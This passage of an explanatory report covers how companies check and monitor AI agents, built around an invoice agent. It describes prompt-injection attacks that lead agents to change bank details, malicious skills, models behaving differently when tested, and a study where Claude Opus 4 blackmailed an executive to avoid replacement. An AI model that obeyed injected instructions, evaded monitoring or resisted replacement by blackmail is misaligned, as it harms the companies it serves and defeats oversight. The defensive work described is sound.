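Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from getting its models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

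Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then compared several designs. Their costs are relative to the previous generation of classifiers:

| Design | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads every exchange in full | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
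| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. The formula accounts for most of the saving from using one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so its cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe passes on about 5.5%, so its cascade uses about 0.055 times as much. This is an eightfold reduction from the small classifier's cascade, the same as Cunningham and colleagues reported.

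If the original overhead was 23.7%, a system with 3.5% of that overhead would add about 0.8% to the cost of running the model. This estimate is rough because the two papers tested different versions, but it is close to the figure of about 1% in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

Other AI companies use similar designs. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a Gemini model, and the combination performs better than that model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI runs a fast topic classifier and then a reasoning model. It also monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. Monitoring what agents do may therefore remain expensive even for companies that already use cascades.

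Most customers can't use a probe, because they have no access to the internal workings of the models they rent. They could still use fixed rules, a z-score or a small classifier as the low-compute check. But they may not get the same savings or accuracy, since Anthropic's system detects dangerous knowledge and theirs would detect hijacked or faulty agents.

#### What a cascade misses

A cascade never applies its expensive check to anything that the cheap check clears. The expensive check can also wrongly clear something that the cheap one flagged. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic published the results for both:

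| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The careful stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases.

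In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. An invoice agent's classifier could make the same mistake if a clerk wrote "sort out this supplier" and the agent changed the supplier's bank details. A company could require explicit approval for such changes, however the clerk words her request.

### Monitoring in proportion to risk

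Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor an agent according to the harm it could do, and that engineering budgets drive most of these decisions today. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. An accounts department could divide its agents like this:

| Agent's job | Inline check | Offline detection | Text to store |
|---|---|---|---|
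| Summarises meeting notes | None | Daily totals | None |
| Answers suppliers' questions | On outgoing emails | Baseline of records read | Tool arguments |
| Changes supplier records or drafts payments | On every change and payment, failing closed | Baseline, fixed rules and review of whole runs | Prompts, arguments and results, with restricted access |

The company should review this list whenever an agent gets a new tool. If the meeting-notes agent can now send email, it no longer belongs in the first row. The same is true if it starts passing text to the payment agent, because a poisoned document could then affect that agent too.

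Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network monitoring, where security teams reduced costs by recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. A sample can easily miss a single poisoned run, so a company should sample only its low-risk agents and record every payment.

Reviewers' time is limited too. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of security operations staff experience burnout, and note that judging an agent's decision often requires knowledge of the work. Someone in accounts payable may recognise a legitimate change of bank faster than a security analyst would, so the company could send those alerts directly to accounts payable. The reviewer shouldn't be the person who started the run, since that person may already have approved the payment without noticing anything wrong.

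### The clerk's prompts in the security log

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people who use it. Copilot Studio sends recent chat history to the security service with each tool call, and Microsoft says customers can't choose which data it shares. If the clerk asks the agent to help her word a request for medical leave and then to find an invoice, the tool call for the invoice could also send her leave request to an outside security company. Microsoft warns that the provider may store the data in another region and handle it under different policies.

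The security company may also keep text that it doesn't use to make decisions. CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and inputs, but it also logs the clerk's latest message and the conversation history. Customers can choose to log only metadata. According to CrowdStrike's description, this shouldn't affect which tool calls it blocks.

False alarms make the privacy problem worse. If only one alert in 1,000 is real, an analyst who opens the conversation behind every alert will read 999 innocent conversations for each real alert. She could instead start with the metadata and open the text only if the metadata doesn't explain the alert, with each access logged.

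Srikumar and Nguyen recommend building privacy into the format of the logs from the start, including what they contain, who can read them and how long the company keeps them. For example, a company might keep the number of records an agent reads for a year, so it can compare month-ends, but delete the clerk's prompts after 30 days unless an investigation needs them.

Even logs without text can reveal a lot about an employee. When the agent works with the clerk's delegated access, its records show when she starts work, how many invoices she handles and how long she pauses between them. A manager could use this data to judge her performance, although the company collected it to catch attackers. The company should decide in advance whether to allow this, and tell its staff what it decided. In some countries it also has to involve staff representatives. In Germany, for example, works councils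 have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

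## Checks made before an agent is switched on

A pre-deployment check is any review or test of an agent before a company switches it on or releases a new version. Teams usually start with checks that need only documents and settings, then examine the code, and run the agent last. For the invoice agent, that means registering it, reviewing its permissions, scanning its code and third-party components, testing it on sample invoices, and then running test attacks against it.

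### Registration and permissions

A developer registers an agent by recording its purpose, owner, model, tools and account in the company's inventory. An analyst can then look up whom to call if the agent starts changing bank details. The analyst can't tell from the entry whether the developer described the agent accurately, and the inventory leaves out agents that nobody registered. An entry also goes out of date when the owner changes jobs, so the company should name a deputy too.

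In a permission review, a reviewer lists the permissions that the agent's account has but its job doesn't require. The review has to include inherited permissions. If the IT department puts the invoice agent in a "Finance applications" group that can read the payroll database, the agent can read it too, although nobody decided that it should.

Delegated access makes the review harder because the agent's permissions depend on who starts it. A reviewer who tests the agent from a clerk's account will miss what it can do when a finance director starts it, so the review should cover use by the most privileged person allowed to use the agent.

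A permission review can't show how an agent will use the access it keeps, for example, whether it will email a supplier list to an outsider.

### Scanning code and third-party components

Ordinary code scanners check an agent's source code and its list of software libraries for known vulnerabilities, passwords left in the code and libraries from doubtful sources. They weren't designed to assess the plain-language instructions that determine part of the agent's behaviour.

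The problem is most obvious with skills, which are packages of instructions, often with some code, that an agent uses to do a task. Suppose the invoice agent's developer installs a public skill for reading scanned invoices. The skill can then use the agent's access to files, passwords and the network.

#### Behavioral Integrity Verification

At Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose threat research team is called Unit 42, Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, developed a way to compare what a skill declares with what it does. The method covers three surfaces: the skill's metadata, its code and its natural-language instructions. The metadata supplies the declared capabilities, and the code and instructions supply the actual ones. Both lists draw on the same 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over the network, so software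 can subtract one from the other:

```
undeclared = actual capabilities - declared capabilities
unused     = declared capabilities - actual capabilities
```

If the invoice-reading skill declares only that it reads files but its code also sends data to an outside address, the network access is undeclared. Undeclared capabilities are more dangerous than declared capabilities that the code never uses, which are often left over from a copied template.

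Conventional program analysis extracts capabilities from the code, and a language model extracts them from the text. The software also looks for dangerous combinations, such as code that reads a file, encodes the contents and sends them out.

Wu and colleagues scanned 49,943 skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 250,706 deviations, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one. Including deviations that didn't fit any of the paper's categories raises that share to 91.0%.

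A set of rules and a language model then classified the likely cause of 163,754 deviations. They attributed 81.1% to developer oversight, including a few thousand ambiguous cases, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The adversarial share was 10% for undeclared file access, 56% for credentials and 96% for instructions that try to control the agent. An undeclared instruction of this kind is therefore a much better reason to reject a skill than undeclared file access.

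Many skills with a mismatch need only better documentation. The paper puts these at 57.9% of the registry. *Trust No Skill* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), a shorter account on Unit 42's site, gives 72.5%, which appears to be the share of skills with a mismatch, not of all skills. Both report that 5.0% of skills carry multi-stage attack chains and need a security review.

These are a classifier's predictions, and nobody ran the skills to confirm them. People checked a sample of the extracted capabilities, but not the intent labels. The method had an F1 score of 0.949 for detecting malicious skills on a 906-skill benchmark, but 360 of the 404 malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the researchers generated using other groups' methods. The method caught only 28 of the 44 real ones.

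#### When scanners disagree

A clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the same registry. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged just 0.69% of all skills.

The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry's automated review had classified as malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive authority, flagged only 14 of them, but it flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills classified as suspicious. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

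Nobody knows how many skills are malicious. Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled 8.8% of skills malicious, while the registry's own review labelled about 0.3%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 hidden malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies use different definitions and collections. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results as alerts because no reliable set of confirmed malicious skills exists. It is sensible for a company to do the same, and a developer should read a skill before installing it on an agent that handles payments.

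A team can also run a suspicious skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment. *MalSkillBench* (2026) does this by giving an agent a request that matches the skill's advertised purpose and recording what happens. This can expose behaviour that a scanner missed, but only if the agent uses the skill and the request triggers the behaviour.

### Testing the agent on its job

To test performance, the team gives the agent a set of tasks with known correct results. For the invoice agent, these might be 200 old invoices, including duplicates, some with no purchase order number and some in foreign currencies. The test produces a score for each task and a trace showing how the agent did it.

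The team should score the steps as well as the result. If the agent drafts the right payment without looking up the purchase order, it passes a test of the final amount but has skipped the check that would catch a false invoice. The team should also repeat each task, because agents can take different steps when given the same input.

The main cloud platforms supply tools for this:

- Google's Agent Development Kit can compare an agent's tool calls and answer with expected ones. Google also has a Gen AI evaluation service.
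- AWS offers AgentCore Evaluations, which scores agents on measures such as whether they chose the right tool.
- Microsoft Foundry has evaluators for tool-call accuracy and for whether the agent kept to its task.

Some pre-deployment testing tools use a language model as the judge, so they share the weaknesses of the judges that review live runs. A high score can't show how the agent will handle an invoice designed to deceive it, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs may not appear in 200 tests.

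### Attacking the agent

In red teaming, testers try to make the agent cause harm. They need test accounts, documents containing attacks and a list of harmful outcomes. For the invoice agent, they might hide an instruction in white text, split a large invoice into two that fall below the approval limit, or ask the agent for a colleague's salary. Red teaming produces traces and an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked.

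A tester should distinguish between an agent that obeyed the white text, one that noticed it and refused, and one that carried on as normal. An agent that carried on may have resisted the attack or may never have opened the attachment, and the trace can show which happened.

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry sends attacks automatically and calculates their success rate. It uses PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming framework, which teams on other clouds can use directly. A general library won't include attacks that depend on the company's payment rules, so someone from accounts payable should help write the test cases.

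Testers can practise on FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable invoice agent. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes it as a hands-on way to learn how agents fail. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a contest in which players earn points by breaking into a system.

Red teaming can prove that an attack works, but it can't prove that no attack does.

### Praxen and the invoice agent's remit

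Reviewers can also compare the whole agent, including its permissions, code and settings, with its remit. Exabeam calls this Agent Behavior Verification, and it released Praxen, its open-source tool for the job, on 23 June 2026. The user writes the remit first. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

```
Invoice agent: remit, version 1
Owner: head of accounts payable

Mission
  Match invoices to purchase orders and draft payments
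  for a clerk to approve.

The agent must always look up the purchase order before drafting a payment. It must also always stop and ask the clerk if the account number on an invoice differs from the supplier's record.

The agent must never
  3. Read the HR or payroll database.
  4. Change a supplier's bank details and draft a payment
     to that supplier in the same run.
  5. Read more than 100 invoice records per invoice.
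  6. Follow instructions contained in an email or invoice.

The agent may contact
  Suppliers, at the address in the supplier database.
```

Praxen's full template has more sections, including approved channels, data boundaries and escalation rules. Praxen's *Writing Worker Remits* recommends rules that a reader could check against evidence, such as rule 3, rather than instructions like "Be careful with sensitive data". The guide says that a remit usually takes three or four drafts, because some mismatches are mistakes in the remit. Exabeam hopes to use the same remit for monitoring later.

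#### Comparing the remit with the evidence

Praxen runs inside a coding agent, normally Claude Code. The user gives it the remit and a folder of evidence, and a run typically takes 8 to 15 minutes. According to Praxen's *Specification*, it reads the evidence without changing it. Code, deployment settings and logs can each reveal something different, as in this illustrative example:

| Rule | Code | Deployment settings | Logs |
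|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the purchase order | Only the prompt asks for it | Nothing relevant | A lookup before every payment |
| 2. Stop if account numbers differ | Compares the two numbers | The comparison is off | No run has ever stopped |
| 3. Never read payroll | One tool accepts any database query | The account can read payroll | A payroll read every night |

Behaviour analytics would find nothing unusual in any of these rows, because the agent has behaved this way from the start. Before launch, though, the only logs come from test runs, so the nightly read might not appear until later, but the payroll permission would still be visible in the settings.

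Praxen gives each rule one of five statuses. A rule is "Verified" if the evidence supports it, "Partial" if its enforcement is incomplete or easy to bypass, and "Gap" if nothing enforces it. The other two statuses are "Vague Policy" and "Enforcement Not Possible". In Praxen's published examples, a rule that exists only in the agent's prompt usually counts as a "Gap", because the model might not follow it.

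The named checks, as listed in Help Net Security's *Praxen*, cover more than the remit's individual rules. The examples on the right are illustrative:

| Named check | What it might find in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Policy-implementation divergence | The remit requires a purchase order lookup, but the code doesn't |
| Credential exposure | The database password is in a settings file |
| Configuration gaps | The agent can draft an unlimited number of payments |
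| Capability drift | A developer has added a tool that the remit doesn't allow |
| Supply-chain risk | A library can update itself without review |
| Half-wired controls | The settings include a payment limit that no code reads |
| Empty stub files | A file named `fraud_check` contains no code |
| Secondary prompt discovery | A memory file loaded in every run contains instructions |
| Compound signal reasoning | Several faults together let an outsider trigger a payment |

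#### A finding from FinBot

Praxen's makers have published its results for FinBot. Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), completed on 22 May, lists 15 findings, five of them critical. Of the remit's 15 rules, it marks one as verified, four as partial and ten as gaps. This is a shortened version of one critical finding:

```
CRITICAL  Fraud detection can be bypassed
Rule      "Run detect_fraud_patterns before approving any invoice"
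Evidence  finbot_agent.py, line 180: the model decides whether
            to run the fraud check
          finbot_agent.py, line 509: if fraud detection is off,
            every invoice counts as low risk
          admin.py, line 74: anyone can turn it off without
            signing in
Fix       Run the fraud check inside the approval function
```

A developer can read those lines and confirm the problem in minutes. The fix is also sound, since it no longer depends on the model to run the check.

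FinBot is an easy target, however, because its faults are deliberate. A comment beside one of them describes the code as intentionally vulnerable. The example shows what a finding looks like but is poor evidence that Praxen would find a subtle fault in ordinary code.

Each report also includes a maturity score from 0 to 5, which was 0.60 for FinBot. The score depends on what the user supplies, because Praxen treats missing evidence of a control as a missing control. If the company has a payment limit at its bank but doesn't document it in the folder, the score will be too low.

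#### Repeated runs

A language model makes the judgements, so two runs on the same evidence can differ. Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability* says the main findings recur, but the count at each severity level can shift by two or three. The maturity score usually stays within 0.3 of its centre and occasionally moves by 0.5. Steve Wilson of Exabeam told Help Net Security that the major findings are "highly stable". For important results, the makers recommend running the analysis three times, reporting the median score with its range, and combining the findings.

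Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026) of 29 May lists 14 findings, seven of them critical, and gives a score of 0.45. The main problems also appear in the report of 22 May, but one finding from that report is missing from the later one: anyone could read suppliers' bank details without signing in. Comparing the two reports isn't a clean test of whether the tool's results are stable, because the tool's version had changed and the remit had grown from 15 rules to 20. The earlier report rated the exposed bank details as low, but an accounts department would probably consider them serious, so it should read the minor findings too.

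Findings can also disappear within a single run. Praxen's *Usage* warns that if the evidence is more text than the coding agent can hold, the software may lose early findings when it summarises them, without showing an error. *Usage* recommends a fresh session and a narrow selection of files. Reusing the session that helped write the remit is a bad choice because the agent tends to skim files it has already read.

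A compromised agent could interfere with Praxen, although the specification rules this out because the two run separately. Praxen's model reads the agent's files, and an attacker could put instructions for the model in one of them. The reports stay on the user's computer, but the coding agent sends the text it reads to its model provider, so a company should remove customer data from the logs first.

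#### No independent measure of accuracy

No independent measurement of Praxen's accuracy seems to exist. Before each release, the makers run Praxen on twelve agents and compare the results with earlier ones. This mainly tests consistency, so a fault that every version has missed would go unnoticed. The tests also include a few known faults that Praxen must find, such as two empty security files in the coding agent Devika, but the makers chose these faults themselves and report no false-alarm rate.

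A company can run a small test of Praxen's accuracy itself. For example, it could put ten known faults in a copy of its invoice agent, count how many Praxen finds, and ask a developer how many of the other findings are wrong.

### How tests differ from production

A test covers only the conditions that the team sets up. FinBot normally uses an OpenAI model, but it switches to fixed rules when the connection is down. Under those rules, phrases such as "ceo approved" in an invoice's description can help the invoice avoid human review. A team that tests only with a working connection would never run this code. Praxen found the problem by reading the code, but reading code can't show what the model will do with a real invoice.

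A saved set of attacks also doesn't change as attackers adapt to defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. If the invoice agent blocks all 50 white-text attacks in a library, the testers should use what they learned from the failed attacks to write new ones.

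A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline, and tests of agents were easier to recognise than tests of chat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had since become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment.

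Agents sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, and the scenario was very different from invoice processing. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same way in production as in an obvious test.

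An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" with the account number 12345678 is an obvious test. Copies of last month's invoices, with their usual layouts and plausible account numbers, give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The test still needs its own payment system, with no connection to the real one, because some agent tests in 2026 reached live systems.

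## How checks and monitoring divide the work

Pre-deployment checks are usually better placed to catch a failure if the evidence exists before launch, and runtime monitoring if it appears later. The invoice agent's settings show its access to payroll before the first run, but a poisoned invoice may not exist until after launch.

| Failure | Better placed | Why | What the other stage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
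| Excess permissions | Checks | The settings list them, and a permission that the agent never uses leaves nothing in the logs | Monitoring shows which permissions the agent never needs |
| Exposed credentials | Checks | A scanner can find a password in the code before anyone copies it | Monitoring can flag its use from an unfamiliar address |
| Malicious component | Checks | A developer can reject it before it has any access | Monitoring can catch code that stays quiet in tests or arrives in an update |
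| Prompt injection from live content | Monitoring, with inline checks | The attacker writes the text after launch | Red teaming estimates how often such attacks work, and a permission review limits the damage |
| Stolen token | Monitoring | The theft happens after launch, and the agent itself hasn't changed | The company can shorten the token's life and restrict where it works |
| Misuse by an authorised user | Monitoring | Permissions allow the request, and only the context makes it wrong | A review can limit what each user can do through the agent |
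| Model update | Checks, if the company chooses the date | It can run both versions on the same saved invoices | Monitoring can catch a change that the provider makes without notice |
| Slow drift | Monitoring | There is no release to test, and the change shows only against an old baseline | Repeating the launch tests gives a second fixed comparison |
| Irreversible action | Inline checks | An alert after the payment is too late | Before launch, the company decides which actions need approval and tests the block |

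Monitoring can still miss misuse that it is better placed to catch than a pre-deployment review. If a clerk uses the agent to pay her cousin's company for work the company never did, a reviewer can't foresee it, and comparing the payments with a baseline may not reveal it either, because they look like all the others.

Praxen's specification traces most agent security failures to a misconfigured tool or unreviewed skill, live behaviour that contradicts the policy, or a control that never fires. Pre-deployment checks and runtime monitoring both have trouble with the last of these, because a payment block that has stopped nothing in six months may be broken or may have had nothing to stop. A company can test the block by sending the agent an invoice with a wrong account number every month.

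In @IT's *暴走するAIエージェントにどう気づくか*, a Japanese article sponsored by Exabeam, Steve Wilson argues that an attacker takes over an agent gradually, and that the agent's drift from normal behaviour leaves time to notice and limit the harm. That may be true of an attacker who explores a network for days, but the hijacked invoice run takes about 13 seconds.

### What 300 clean test runs leave open

Suppose the invoice agent passes all 300 test runs. It may still fail occasionally, because a rare failure could easily not occur in 300 runs.

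If the agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from -ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. With 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, or up to 100 failures a day for a company with 10,000 runs a day.

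| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. At 1%, an agent that handles 60 invoices a day would get about three wrong in a working week, which a clerk might catch by hand. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

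The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble production. Running 30 invoices ten times each gives 300 runs, but the sample is closer to 30 for judging how the agent handles an unfamiliar invoice. The bound doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker looks for an invoice that works and sends it again, rather than picking invoices at random.

Production supplies far more runs than any test, so monitoring can in principle tighten the bound within days. But a quiet day is only evidence if monitoring would have noticed a failure. If it detects a share d of failures, n runs without an alert give:

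```
p ≈ 3 / (d × n)
```

If monitoring detects 30% of failures (d = 30%), the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or ten failures a day, after 10,000 runs without an alert. Perfect detection would lower that limit to three a day.

### Why two layers help less than multiplication suggests

Suppose pre-deployment checks catch 90% of failures and monitoring stops 80% of the rest:

```
remaining = (1 - 0.90) × (1 - 0.80) = 0.02
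```

If pre-deployment checks miss 10% of failures and monitoring stops 80% of those, only 2% of all failures get through. But the 80% rate has to hold for the failures that the checks missed, which are seldom typical. If monitoring stops only 30% of them, 7% get through (0.10 × 0.70), three and a half times as many.

A vendor could accurately report that its monitoring stops 80% of failures, while a customer who also runs pre-deployment checks finds that it stops only 30% of the failures those checks miss. Suppose the checks would catch 90 out of 100 failures. Monitoring on its own might stop 77 of those 90 and 3 of the other 10, for a total of 80. The checks would have caught the 77 anyway, so monitoring adds only the 3.

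Pre-deployment checks and runtime monitoring can both miss a failure when the same features make it hard to catch at each stage. An agent that reads the payroll database is easy to spot in both its settings and its logs. But a wrong account number in an otherwise normal payment is hard for a tester to anticipate and hard to detect by comparison with a baseline. Using the same language model to evaluate the agent before launch and its traces afterwards adds to the risk, because the model may make the same mistake twice.

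The company can reduce the overlap between what checks and monitoring miss by having them use different kinds of evidence. If a language model reviewed the code, ordinary code could compare account numbers at runtime, and a clerk could phone the supplier about any new one. If the company designs monitoring to look for the problems that checks miss, it can catch a larger share of those than of problems overall. For example, checks can't catch a stolen token, so a rule that flags unfamiliar addresses is aimed entirely at a problem they miss.

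To measure how often monitoring stops failures that the checks missed, the company would reproduce a sample of those failures safely in a copy of the production system. It needs more than a handful, because if monitoring stopped 3 out of 10, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

### The invoice agent through a full cycle

The details of this example are illustrative. The head of accounts payable writes version 1 of the remit, using the rules from the earlier example. The permission review shows that the agent can read payroll through a group membership, and the IT department removes that access. The agent keeps `update_supplier` because correcting suppliers' phone numbers is part of its job.

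The next step is a limited release. One clerk uses the agent for 20 familiar suppliers, about ten invoices a day, and a colleague checks every payment against the paper invoice. After 30 working days, that makes 300 runs. If all of them are clean, the company can put the failure rate for those suppliers below about 1%. The runs also provide a first baseline for normal behaviour. Because a person checks each one, a fault present from the start is less likely to become part of that baseline.

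#### Turning the remit into monitoring rules

Praxen's *Worker Remit*, the template for these documents, has fields that suit monitoring as well as review. They include the agent's normal cadence, its typical tools and destinations, and acceptable retries. Its escalation rules sort conditions by response: halt the agent and alert someone, alert without halting, or only log. The security team could translate the invoice agent's remit like this:

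| Part of the remit | Entry | Monitoring rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never allowed | Change bank details and pay the same supplier in one run | `update_supplier` changes an account number, then `draft_payment` names the same supplier | Halt and alert |
| Authorised counterparties | Suppliers, at the address in the database | An email to any other address | Halt and alert |
| Typical tools | Six named tools | A call to any other tool | Alert |
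| Normal cadence | About four database reads per invoice | More than eight per invoice over a day | Alert |
| Acceptable retries | Two per call | A third retry | Log only |

The rules that halt the agent need access to the arguments of its tool calls. To stop an email before it is sent, the company must also run the rule inline. The cadence entry in the remit was originally a guess, which the company can replace with the actual figure from the limited release.

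#### An alert and what the company does with it

On a Monday four months later, hidden text in an email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details. On Wednesday, an ordinary-looking invoice arrives with the new account number. The number matches the supplier's record, so the agent drafts the payment. The rule that covers changing bank details and drafting a payment in the same run doesn't fire, because the agent did them in separate runs.

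The company also flags any payment to an account it has never paid, and that rule does fire. The clerk phones the supplier on an old number and learns that it hasn't changed banks. The payment is still a draft, so no money has left.

The company should know who makes that phone call before an alert comes in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST in 2025 found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

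After the incident, version 2 of the remit says the agent must not draft a payment to an account number that changed in the last 30 days unless a person has confirmed it by phone. The developer also saves the two emails as a test case, which has to keep the altered supplier record between runs. If the test resets the database each time, as many test systems do, the agent will pass without having faced the attack.

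#### A new model

When the developer later wants to replace the agent's model, she runs the old and new models on 200 saved invoices. She also tests the new model against the two-email attack 20 times, varying the wording and the delay between the emails. Even if the new model resists every time, its failure rate on that one attack could still be as high as about 15%, so the company keeps the 30-day rule in code and doesn't rely on the model to follow it.

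The security team then compares the agent with its remit again. Praxen accepts production logs and incident reviews as evidence along with the source code, so this time the team can check how the agent behaved over four months as well as how its developer built it. The agent goes back to a limited release, with a new baseline for the new version.

### One policy for both stages

In the cycle above, someone translates the remit into monitoring rules by hand, and again whenever the remit changes. If they forget the 30-day rule, the reviewers will check the agent against version 2 while the monitoring system still applies version 1.

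Exabeam wants to close this gap. When it released Praxen in June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026) described verification as the front end of the same strategy as Agent Behavior Analytics. Wilson told Help Net Security, "Our aim is a single policy." The same article reported that the two capabilities were separate for now, and Wilson said he expected them to become increasingly connected.

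The company's later announcements come somewhat closer to a joint policy but don't include one. By August, Exabeam's *Open source security for an increasingly agentic world* placed Praxen and the recording library Observra in a five-step loop of define, verify, observe, analyse and improve, but still described them as projects that customers can use independently. The October release, as reported by Help Net Security, added detection of rogue agents and behavioural drift in Claude Enterprise, without mentioning the remit. In late November, Business News This Week's *Exabeam Named a Seven-Time Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (2026) reprinted Exabeam's own list of the year's changes, which doesn't include a shared policy either. For now, customers who want a shared policy have to build the link themselves.

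A single policy would also have a drawback, because anything the remit's author forgot would be missing from both the checks and the monitoring. Version 1 of the invoice agent's remit had such a gap, and the rule that caught the fraud came from the company's payment history instead. A company that adopts a single policy should keep some monitoring that doesn't depend on it.

### The case for constraint over monitoring

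Some engineers think monitoring is secondary to restricting what the agent can do. If it has very few permissions and runs in a closed sandbox, they argue, its mistakes can't do much harm. If the agent can't call `update_supplier` and can pay only approved accounts, the white text attack fails however the model interprets it. These restrictions work from the first day, need no baseline and send no alerts to an analyst.

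Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring software vendor Coralogix, presents much of this argument in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. "A system prompt can describe a boundary," he says. "It cannot enforce one." His company puts a policy check between the agent and its tools. The check might allow a read-only query automatically, require approval for a write and block a destructive action. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials, so it can't bypass the check.

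Assaraf would also limit what the agent reads. More context should add to its knowledge but not its authority, and he proposes testing whether each addition is worthwhile. If giving the invoice agent the whole mailbox barely improves its work but makes prompt injection succeed more often, it should get only the emails from the relevant supplier.

In reply, Srikumar and Nguyen accept that sandboxes and capability limits matter, but point out that these constraints assume a company can predict failures. Monitoring is meant for failures the company can't predict.

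Whoever writes a constraint has to predict which action to prevent, but not what would cause it. A list of approved accounts blocks payments to any other account, whether the cause is instructions hidden in white text, a programming mistake or a bad model update. Constraints can't prevent harm done through actions the agent needs for its job, such as paying a genuine supplier twice or reading 48,210 invoices to check one.

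Constraints also fail. In an incident Assaraf describes, a configuration error gave an agent internet access during a test that should have been closed. A company that relies on a sandbox therefore has a reason to watch the traffic leaving it. Blocked attempts are worth recording too. If the invoice agent suddenly tries to pay ten accounts that aren't on the list, the constraint has blocked the payments, but someone is probably attacking the system.

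Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because Assaraf's policy check examines each action while the agent runs and is therefore a form of runtime monitoring, done inline. The two sides also disagree about how much to spend on offline detection. For a narrow agent that handles money, the advocates of constraint seem right that a company with a limited budget should buy the approved-accounts list before the anomaly scores. For a general office assistant, most constraints tight enough to help would also stop it from working, so the company has to rely more on detection.

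The balance may be shifting towards constraint as agents do more than read. According to a figure cited by Srikumar and Nguyen, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out transactions, grew from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties both before and after deployment, but mainly for high-risk systems. The invoice agent probably isn't one. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually qualify. The monitoring software might also qualify if a company uses it to evaluate the clerk's performance, because Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour.

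The Act separates providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

The dates changed in July 2026. European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July, postponed most duties for high-risk systems:

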